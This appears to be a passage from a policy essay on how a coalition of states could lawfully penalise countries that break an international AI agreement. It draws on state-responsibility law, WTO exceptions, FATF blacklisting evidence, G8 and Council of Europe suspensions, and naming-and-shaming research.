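A coalition would want its penalties to be lawful, partly because unlawful penalties would give reluctant governments an excuse to stay out. The main legal text is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts treat much of the Articles' content as binding custom, although they aren't a treaty.

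Under the Articles, a state injured by another's breach may take countermeasures, acts that would normally break its own obligations, such as suspending a trade promise. The injured state must first call on the violator to comply and offer to negotiate, though it can act at once if it urgently needs to protect its rights. It must use countermeasures only to restore compliance, keep them proportionate to the injury and end them when the violator complies. It may not use or threaten force. The sabotage and air strikes in MIRI's draft would therefore need another legal basis, such as self-defence.

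Proportionality could limit the penalty for submitting a chip register late. It would probably not prevent a severe response to a hidden training run, because proportionality under the Articles also depends on how serious the breach was.

It is unsettled whether states that a breach has not directly injured may take countermeasures. Under Article 48 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, they may demand that the violator stop if it has broken an obligation owed to a whole group. But Article 54 says only that they may take "lawful measures", which may or may not include countermeasures. The Commission thought at the time that there was too little practice to decide. Many countries far from the war have since frozen Russian assets over Ukraine. Some lawyers count this as evidence that uninjured states may take countermeasures, although the governments involved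 seldom described their measures that way.

Whether uninjured states can lawfully take countermeasures may matter less for members of an AI treaty. Article 42 of the Articles on State Responsibility borrows the Vienna Convention's test for suspending a treaty, and treats every other party as injured if a breach radically changes the position of them all. A forbidden training run would arguably do this, so each member could respond as an injured state. The treaty could remove the remaining doubt by listing the penalties that members accept in advance.

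A superpower that never joined the agreement is a harder case. It would not have broken any promise to stop training, so the coalition would have no breach to justify countermeasures. The coalition could still take unfriendly but lawful steps, which lawyers call retorsion, such as ending research partnerships or refusing visas. Cutting off chips or closing markets would need a justification in trade law.

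The target might also claim that the economic pressure was illegal. Székely (2024), in *Export Restrictions in the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum Computing*, finds it unclear whether export controls on AI count as economic coercion, and whether international law forbids such coercion. Under a 1970 UN declaration, no state may use economic measures to make another give up its sovereign rights. Székely favours a broad reading of this principle and notes that the United States also took a broad view of it during the 1973 oil embargo.

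In its Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice did not regard the American trade embargo on Nicaragua as a breach of the customary rule against intervention, but it did find that the embargo violated a friendship treaty between the two countries. A coalition that restricted trade to enforce an AI agreement would therefore face more legal risk from particular treaties, above all those of the WTO, than from any general ban on economic pressure.

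### What WTO rules allow

WTO members may not normally ban imports from or exports to one another, or charge one member a higher tariff than the rest. A climate club or an AI coalition would do that to outsiders. WTO members could grant a waiver, as they did in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, under which countries stop trading rough diamonds with non-participants to keep rebel groups from financing wars with diamond sales. But in practice they grant waivers by consensus, so the United States or China could block one aimed at itself.

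A coalition whose trade measures would otherwise break WTO rules would have to rely on the general exceptions. These cover measures that protect human life or health, or conserve natural resources, provided that the country applying them doesn't discriminate arbitrarily. In 1998 the WTO's appeals body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that didn't require nets designed to spare sea turtles. It accepted the ban's purpose, but found that the United States had negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others. After the United States negotiated more widely and made the rules more flexible, the appeals body approved the ban in 2001. A coalition that had offered membership to everyone on fair terms would therefore have a stronger legal case.

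In 2024 a panel took a similar approach to EU limits on palm-oil fuel, which Malaysia had challenged. It accepted that the EU could act against deforestation abroad but criticised how the EU had designed and run the scheme. These cases help an AI coalition because they show that a country can sometimes restrict a product based on how it was made.

The security exception lets a member do what "it considers necessary" for its essential security in certain circumstances, including a war or "other emergency in international relations". The United States argues that each government alone decides when this applies. Panels have disagreed with this view since 2019, when one upheld Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian transit trade but checked for itself that an emergency existed. In December 2022 other panels rejected the American security defence for tariffs on steel and aluminium, and for a rule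 on labelling goods from Hong Kong, because they found no such emergency.

A secret training run far over the limit might well count as an emergency, especially if inspectors had confirmed it. A permanent tariff on every country outside an AI club would be harder to defend, because it would apply even when there was no emergency.

The 2022 rulings have no force because the United States appealed them to the WTO's appeals body, which it had already left without judges. Some members, including the EU, China and Japan, have agreed to use an interim appeals system among themselves, but the United States has not. If the United States challenged a coalition's penalties and won, the losing coalition member could block the ruling in the same way, unless it had promised not to appeal. The coalition's legal position would then matter mostly for persuading its own members and the states still deciding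 whether to join, and would not stop the United States or China from retaliating without permission.

### Whether a border agency could recognise a violator's AI

The members of the Montreal Protocol originally planned a third ban, on products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronic parts cleaned with them. They never adopted it, because experts judged it impracticable: nobody could tell from a product whether CFCs had been used to make it. The protocol's trade bans have rough counterparts in AI.

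| Montreal ban | AI counterpart | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| The chemical itself | Advanced chips | Shipping records and serial numbers |
| Products containing it | Devices or software with a violator's model inside | Sometimes the files, otherwise the seller's word |
| Products made with it | A drug or car that engineers designed with the model | Almost nothing |

The third row is the most awkward for proposals such as that of Trager and colleagues, in which certified countries would ban goods with uncertified AI anywhere in their supply chains. A car designed with an illegal model may be identical to one designed without it. Importers could require declarations from suppliers, but checking them would mean auditing companies in the country that had refused inspection.

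AI services are even harder to restrict, because a customer in Germany can send a question to a model in Virginia and get the answer in seconds without anything going through customs. Regulators could block the provider's website, payments and contracts with local companies, but a reseller in a third country could pass on the same answers under another name. Services also fall under different WTO rules, which let each member choose which services to open to foreigners, so the legality of a ban could vary between members.

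Trade restrictions can be hard to enforce even for chemicals. In the 1990s, smugglers brought large quantities of new CFCs into the United States by labelling them as recycled CFCs, which remained legal, and laboratory tests could not distinguish the two. Customers would have similar trouble telling a company's permitted AI model from a forbidden one, since they see only the output. The forbidden model might also never reach a market, particularly if a government built it for military use.

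A uniform tariff avoids much of this, because a customs officer needs to know only where the goods came from. The coalition would charge it on American or Chinese cars, medicines and machinery, whether or not AI helped make them. This makes the tariff enforceable, but the tariff also hurts the coalition's own consumers and companies that had nothing to do with the violation, and it does not slow the training run.

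## Reputational exclusion: blacklists, suspensions and lost standing

Unlike a tariff, distrusting a violator does little harm to the countries that impose the penalty. Once inspectors have reported a hidden training run, each government can decide for itself to trust the violator less, without a vote or a budget. It has no reason to leave this to others, because a government that goes on trusting the violator may be the next victim. Reputational exclusion therefore largely avoids the second-order free-rider problem. It is less clear whether exclusion hurts a strong state enough to matter.

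### What a broken promise costs

In *Reputation and International Law*, Andrew Guzman (2008) argued that states value a reputation for keeping agreements because it lets them make promises that others believe. Suppose a government would gain 10 from an agreement if its partner complied and lose 20 if the partner cheated. If it puts the chance of compliance at 90 percent, the agreement is worth 7 on average. If an earlier breach by the partner has lowered that estimate to 60 percent, the agreement is worth −2, and the government will sign only if the partner offers something extra, such as a deposit or more intrusive inspections.

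Besides reputation, Guzman argued, states comply without a police force because the other parties may stop complying in return or may retaliate. *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008), a discussion of his book on the law blog Opinio Juris, noted that neither threat works very well in treaties with many members. An AI agreement would have the same trouble, because answering one forbidden training run with another would restart the race.

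The main objection is that a state can have a bad reputation in one field and a good one in another. The United States is behind on its UN dues, for example, yet investors still lend to it. In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, Downs and Jones (2002) argued that reputation's influence is weaker and more complicated than most scholars assume. They argued that a breach gives others reason to expect more breaches mainly in agreements that impose similar burdens, or that the violator values no more than the one it broke. A state that cheated for the chance of superintelligence would have shown that it breaks promises when the prize is enormous. Its arms control partners would learn a lot from that, but its partners in a fishing treaty would learn very little.

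Security agreements may be different. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, a law review article, argues that a state that breaks a security commitment shows a threatening lack of restraint, and that other states have historically responded by forming alliances against it, arming themselves and refusing informal cooperation. These losses are much heavier than exclusion from the next treaty, and they are probably the worst reputational damage that a violator of an AI agreement would suffer. But rivals that armed themselves in response might do so by building the systems the agreement forbids.

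### How a list with no fines changed the law in a hundred countries

The best evidence that a bad reputation can change policy comes from banking. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about 40 members. Its standards aren't legally binding and it cannot fine anyone, but it can publish a list of countries that fall short.

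Assessors first visit a country and rate both its laws and how well they work. Under the September 2024 rules in FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, a country entered review if, for example, it did badly on three or more of six key recommendations or had low effectiveness on six or more of eleven outcomes. It then had a year to fix the problems before FATF could name it publicly. FATF (2024) changed the criteria that October to ease the pressure on the least developed countries and focus on countries that pose greater risks.

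A country that promises to carry out an action plan goes on FATF's "grey list". The "black list" is for the worst cases. After FATF's October 2026 meeting it held only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). FATF asks its members to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea.

Côte d'Ivoire followed the usual course from listing to reform to removal. FATF put it on the grey list in October 2024 over weaknesses in how it detected illegal payments. The country then tightened bank supervision, made it easier to find out who owns a company, and prosecuted more cases. In June 2026 FATF judged its reform plan substantially complete and agreed to send a team to check. FATF removed the country that October, two years after listing it, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial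 Reforms* (2026). By October 2024 FATF had publicly named 112 countries and territories, and 85 of them had made the reforms and left the process, according to FATF figures reproduced by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence service.

Banks react to the FATF list because it is a clear signal that fits easily into their risk models, the political scientist Julia Morse explained in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*. Regulators require banks to check who their customers are and to look harder at risky ones, and they punish banks that don't. Standard Chartered, for instance, had to pay $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches. But nobody tells banks exactly which customers are risky, so they use the list. Payments to a listed country become slower and more expensive, and some banks stop serving it. The law doesn't require this. According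 to the National Law Review article, grey-listing does not by itself require extra checks on every customer connected to the country.

The listed country's banks, which seldom ask for more regulation, then press their government to comply. In the Philippines, where many families live on money that relatives send from abroad, remittance companies became important advocates for reform.

Morse reports that about 20 countries had strong laws against financing terrorism in 2009, and more than 100 did some six years later. Nearly all the countries FATF listed had passed such a law within five years of listing, compared with about a quarter of the others, and she estimates that listing made a country eight times as likely to adopt one. This may be partly because FATF lists countries with gaps in their laws and tells them which gaps to close. Still, Germany and Brazil, which were not listed, were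 slower to pass such laws than many listed countries.

However, passing a law may change little in practice. FATF's president said in October 2026 that the world's least developed countries had low effectiveness in 84 percent of the outcomes that assessors rated, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Members of an AI agreement could likewise pass model laws while nobody checks the data centres.

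### Whether the lists really hurt

Researchers disagree about how much capital a country loses when FATF grey-lists it. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They used a statistical technique that selects relevant controls from a long list of candidates, such as interest rates, growth and credit ratings, and found that capital inflows fell by 7.6 percent of GDP on average after grey-listing. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, used similar methods and also looked for a sudden drop on the date of the announcement. They found a fall of only 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP.

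The evidence that listing reduces bank lending is weaker still. Morse had estimated that lending to countries on the FATF list fell by about 15 percent, but gaps in the data left only ten listed countries in her sample. When other researchers reran the analysis with 47, the estimated fall shrank to about 2 percent and was no longer statistically significant. People who vet customers for banks told them that the FATF list is one of dozens or even hundreds that banks consult. Many banks also buy detailed profiles of individual customers, which are far more informative than nationality. A group of thirteen large banks has a standard questionnaire for vetting other banks, and none of its 107 questions mentions any FATF list.

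The financial harm is therefore probably real but modest, and smaller than many governments believe. Their overestimate may account for much of the compliance, because a finance minister who expects banks to leave will pass the law before finding out whether they would have. The threat of blacklisting takes little effort and works against a government that can't risk losing the banks. A superpower with good economists could look at the same estimates and refuse to comply.

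There is little evidence about what a listing would do to such a country. Kida and Paetzold left China out of their sample because of its size and other peculiarities. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall was concentrated in emerging economies and in economies more open to trade and foreign capital.

The damage also outlasts the offence. Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows returned after FATF removed a country from the list, probably because banks that have cut a relationship must pay to rebuild it. Morse made the same point about Russia after 2022. About a thousand companies left or went further than sanctions required, often because shareholders and customers wanted them to, and no government could order them to return as part of a peace settlement.

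### Why it worked, and where it stops

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse argues that the body that rates countries must be credible and that the countries must be competing for capital. In her account of the banks, she adds three more conditions, which are a clear standard, a public list, and private firms that expect to lose money if they ignore the list.

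A blacklist can fail without powerful backers. In February 2019 the European Commission proposed its own money-laundering blacklist, which included Saudi Arabia and four American territories. The United States objected, and EU governments rejected the list within weeks. In *The E.U. tried to blacklist countries at high risk for money laundering*, Morse attributed the failure to opposition from two of the world's largest financial sectors.

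FATF has been much gentler with Russia, a powerful member. On the first anniversary of the invasion of Ukraine, FATF (2023) condemned the war and suspended Russia. Russia could no longer attend meetings or see documents, but it remained a member and still had to pay its dues, according to BusinessLIVE's *The JSE weakened the most in five months* (2023). Ukraine has asked FATF to put Russia on the black list. FATF (2024) warned in February 2024 of Russia's growing financial links with countries under countermeasures. But in February 2026 it again took no new decision on Russia, Minfin's *FATF додала Кувейт та Папуа — Нову Гвінею до «сірого» списку* (2026) reported. FATF decides by consensus, and members that trade with Russia have reportedly resisted a listing.

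The United States may provide another test. FATF adopted its new evaluation of the country in October 2026, for publication in December. Morse mentions that American rules on trusts and real estate have let people hide money there. Even if the report is harsh, banks worldwide seem very unlikely to cut back their business with New York.

An AI inspectorate could easily meet the first two conditions, since a limit on training compute is a clearer standard than most of FATF's and publishing a list costs little. The third would be harder to meet. A bank that ignores the FATF list has to worry about its regulator, but no regulator fines an insurer, a cloud company or a pension fund for dealing with a state that broke an AI agreement. The coalition's members would have to pass laws requiring these firms to check the list, for example before lending money for a data centre. Such a list would be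 suited to dealing with a member whose regulator was lazy or understaffed, which is much the same purpose that Trager and colleagues gave their certificates. It would matter much less to American AI companies, which can raise most of their money at home.

### Losing a seat

On 24 March 2014, days after Russia annexed Crimea, the leaders of the other seven G8 countries met in The Hague and cancelled their trip to the summit Russia was due to host in Sochi. They said they would stay away until Russia changed course. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, replied that the G8 was an informal club that could not expel anyone. In 2017, Russia announced that it was leaving permanently.

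When the other members suspended Russia from the G8 over its annexation of Crimea, Russia lost only the prestige of the meetings and some private conversation, because the G8 had no funds, market or technology to withhold. Russia kept its seat in the G20, where it went on meeting the same leaders. Donald Trump has said several times that expelling Russia was a mistake. The suspension may still have been worth doing, because the other seven gave up almost nothing and showed that they condemned the annexation. But the suspension did not get Crimea back, and the leaders who agreed to it in The Hague probably did not expect it to.

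The Council of Europe went a step further and paid for it. In the spring of 2014 its parliamentary assembly took away the Russian delegates' voting rights. In 2017 Russia stopped paying its dues, roughly 7 percent of the organisation's budget. Two years later the assembly gave the voting rights back, although Russia still held Crimea. It was easier for Russia to do without the votes than for the Council to do without the money. (The Council finally expelled Russia in 2022, after the full invasion.)

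### Naming and shaming

Human-rights groups and UN bodies have publicly criticised governments for decades, often with no other penalty available. Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) compared this criticism with how governments in 145 countries then behaved between 1975 and 2000. Governments often improved political rights, for instance by holding elections, but killings and torture seldom fell and sometimes increased. One explanation is that governments make the changes that are easy and visible from outside. A government criticised for a secret AI project might similarly publish a safety plan and carry on with the project.

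Criticism works better when it leads to a loss of funding. In *The Cost of Shame* (2009), James Lebovic and Erik Voeten found that when the UN's human rights commission condemned a country, the World Bank and similar lenders cut aid to that country substantially, while aid from individual governments didn't change overall. Here too, an institution imposed a penalty that individual governments avoided.

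The source of a criticism also matters. Terman and Voeten (2018) studied the UN's regular review of human rights, in which governments make recommendations to one another. Governments went easier on their strategic partners but were more likely to accept recommendations from them. Britain or Japan might therefore get further with Washington than China would if they were willing to speak up, though they would also be the most tempted to keep quiet.

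Publicity helped stop private firms in China from using CFC-11. But a government that had ordered a violation would deny the finding, blame a contractor or accuse the inspectors of spying. A trusted inspectorate makes these excuses less convincing, but some audiences will accept them anyway.

### What an AI violator could be shut out of

In 2024, ten governments and the EU's executive launched or joined a network of AI safety institutes. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, but not China. A violator could, in principle, also be excluded from international standards committees, joint model tests, incident-reporting channels and ordinary scientific exchange. The table gives rough judgments of how serious each exclusion would be.

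| Exclusion from | Cost to the United States | Cost to China | Cost to the other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of safety institutes | Small, as it has its own experts | None at present | Loss of American expertise |
| Standards committees | Moderate, through lost influence | Moderate, for the same reason | Products that may not work together |
| Joint testing | Small | Small | Less access to the models they most need to test |
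| Incident reports | Moderate | Moderate | Less warning of accidents |
| Research exchange | Large, as its laboratories recruit abroad | Moderate | Lost students and co-authors |

Joint testing and incident reports are meant to show outsiders what the leading developers are doing, so excluding the United States or China would deprive the other members of that information when they most needed it. British government testers, for example, rely on American companies to give them models before release. A coalition would do better to keep a violator in these arrangements and demand more information from it.

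The Huawei case suggests that a country can hurt itself by trying to exclude a foreign company from standards work. After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, American engineers were unsure whether they could legally discuss technology with its staff in standards meetings. Some firms held back, while Huawei kept helping to write the rules for 5G networks. In 2020 the Commerce Department issued a rule letting American companies take part again. The engineering society IEEE also barred Huawei employees from reviewing its papers after the listing, but it lifted the ban within days, after Chinese scientists threatened to leave.

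Research exchange looks like the most valuable item on the list, at least to the United States. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 slightly more of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China than in the United States. But a government can't easily stop people from emigrating, and many of the researchers who left a violator's laboratories would be those most worried about what it was doing. The pressure would also take years of recruitment to build.

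Members could make exclusion a stronger penalty by reserving something valuable for themselves, such as the shared computing clusters in MIRI's draft. Losing access to those would matter a good deal to Kenya or Chile but very little to the United States.

### What staying out has cost so far

Two recent declarations give a rough idea of how much the superpowers mind standing apart from other countries. In February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and no signatory appears to have withheld anything from either as a result. India, which had co-chaired the summit, later joined the US-led Pax Silica declaration.

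A year later, at a meeting in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the more than 80 countries present endorsed principles on the military use of AI, such as keeping humans accountable for weapons. Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration* reported that both countries declined, and that officials described a fear of falling behind less constrained rivals. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a similar text at the previous meeting, in Seoul in 2024. Neither refusal stopped other governments from seeking American chips or Chinese trade.

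This is weaker evidence than it may look. Both texts were non-binding, and a state that declines to make a promise hasn't broken one. On Guzman's account, such a state loses none of its reputation for compliance and may even gain a little for being honest about what it won't do. The two cases do suggest that Washington and Beijing will accept general disapproval from middle powers without much thought.

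The United States and China seem to care more about each other's opinion than about that of other states. Nine months after both refused to sign in A Coruña, Trump and Xi reached their own understanding in Shenzhen about human involvement in military operations. If either country broke an AI agreement, its most painful loss would probably be the other's willingness to make the next deal, whether on tariffs, Taiwan or nuclear weapons. A coalition of other states can't impose that loss, but it could make it more likely by supplying inspectors whom both governments believe, so that neither could dismiss the evidence as the other's propaganda.
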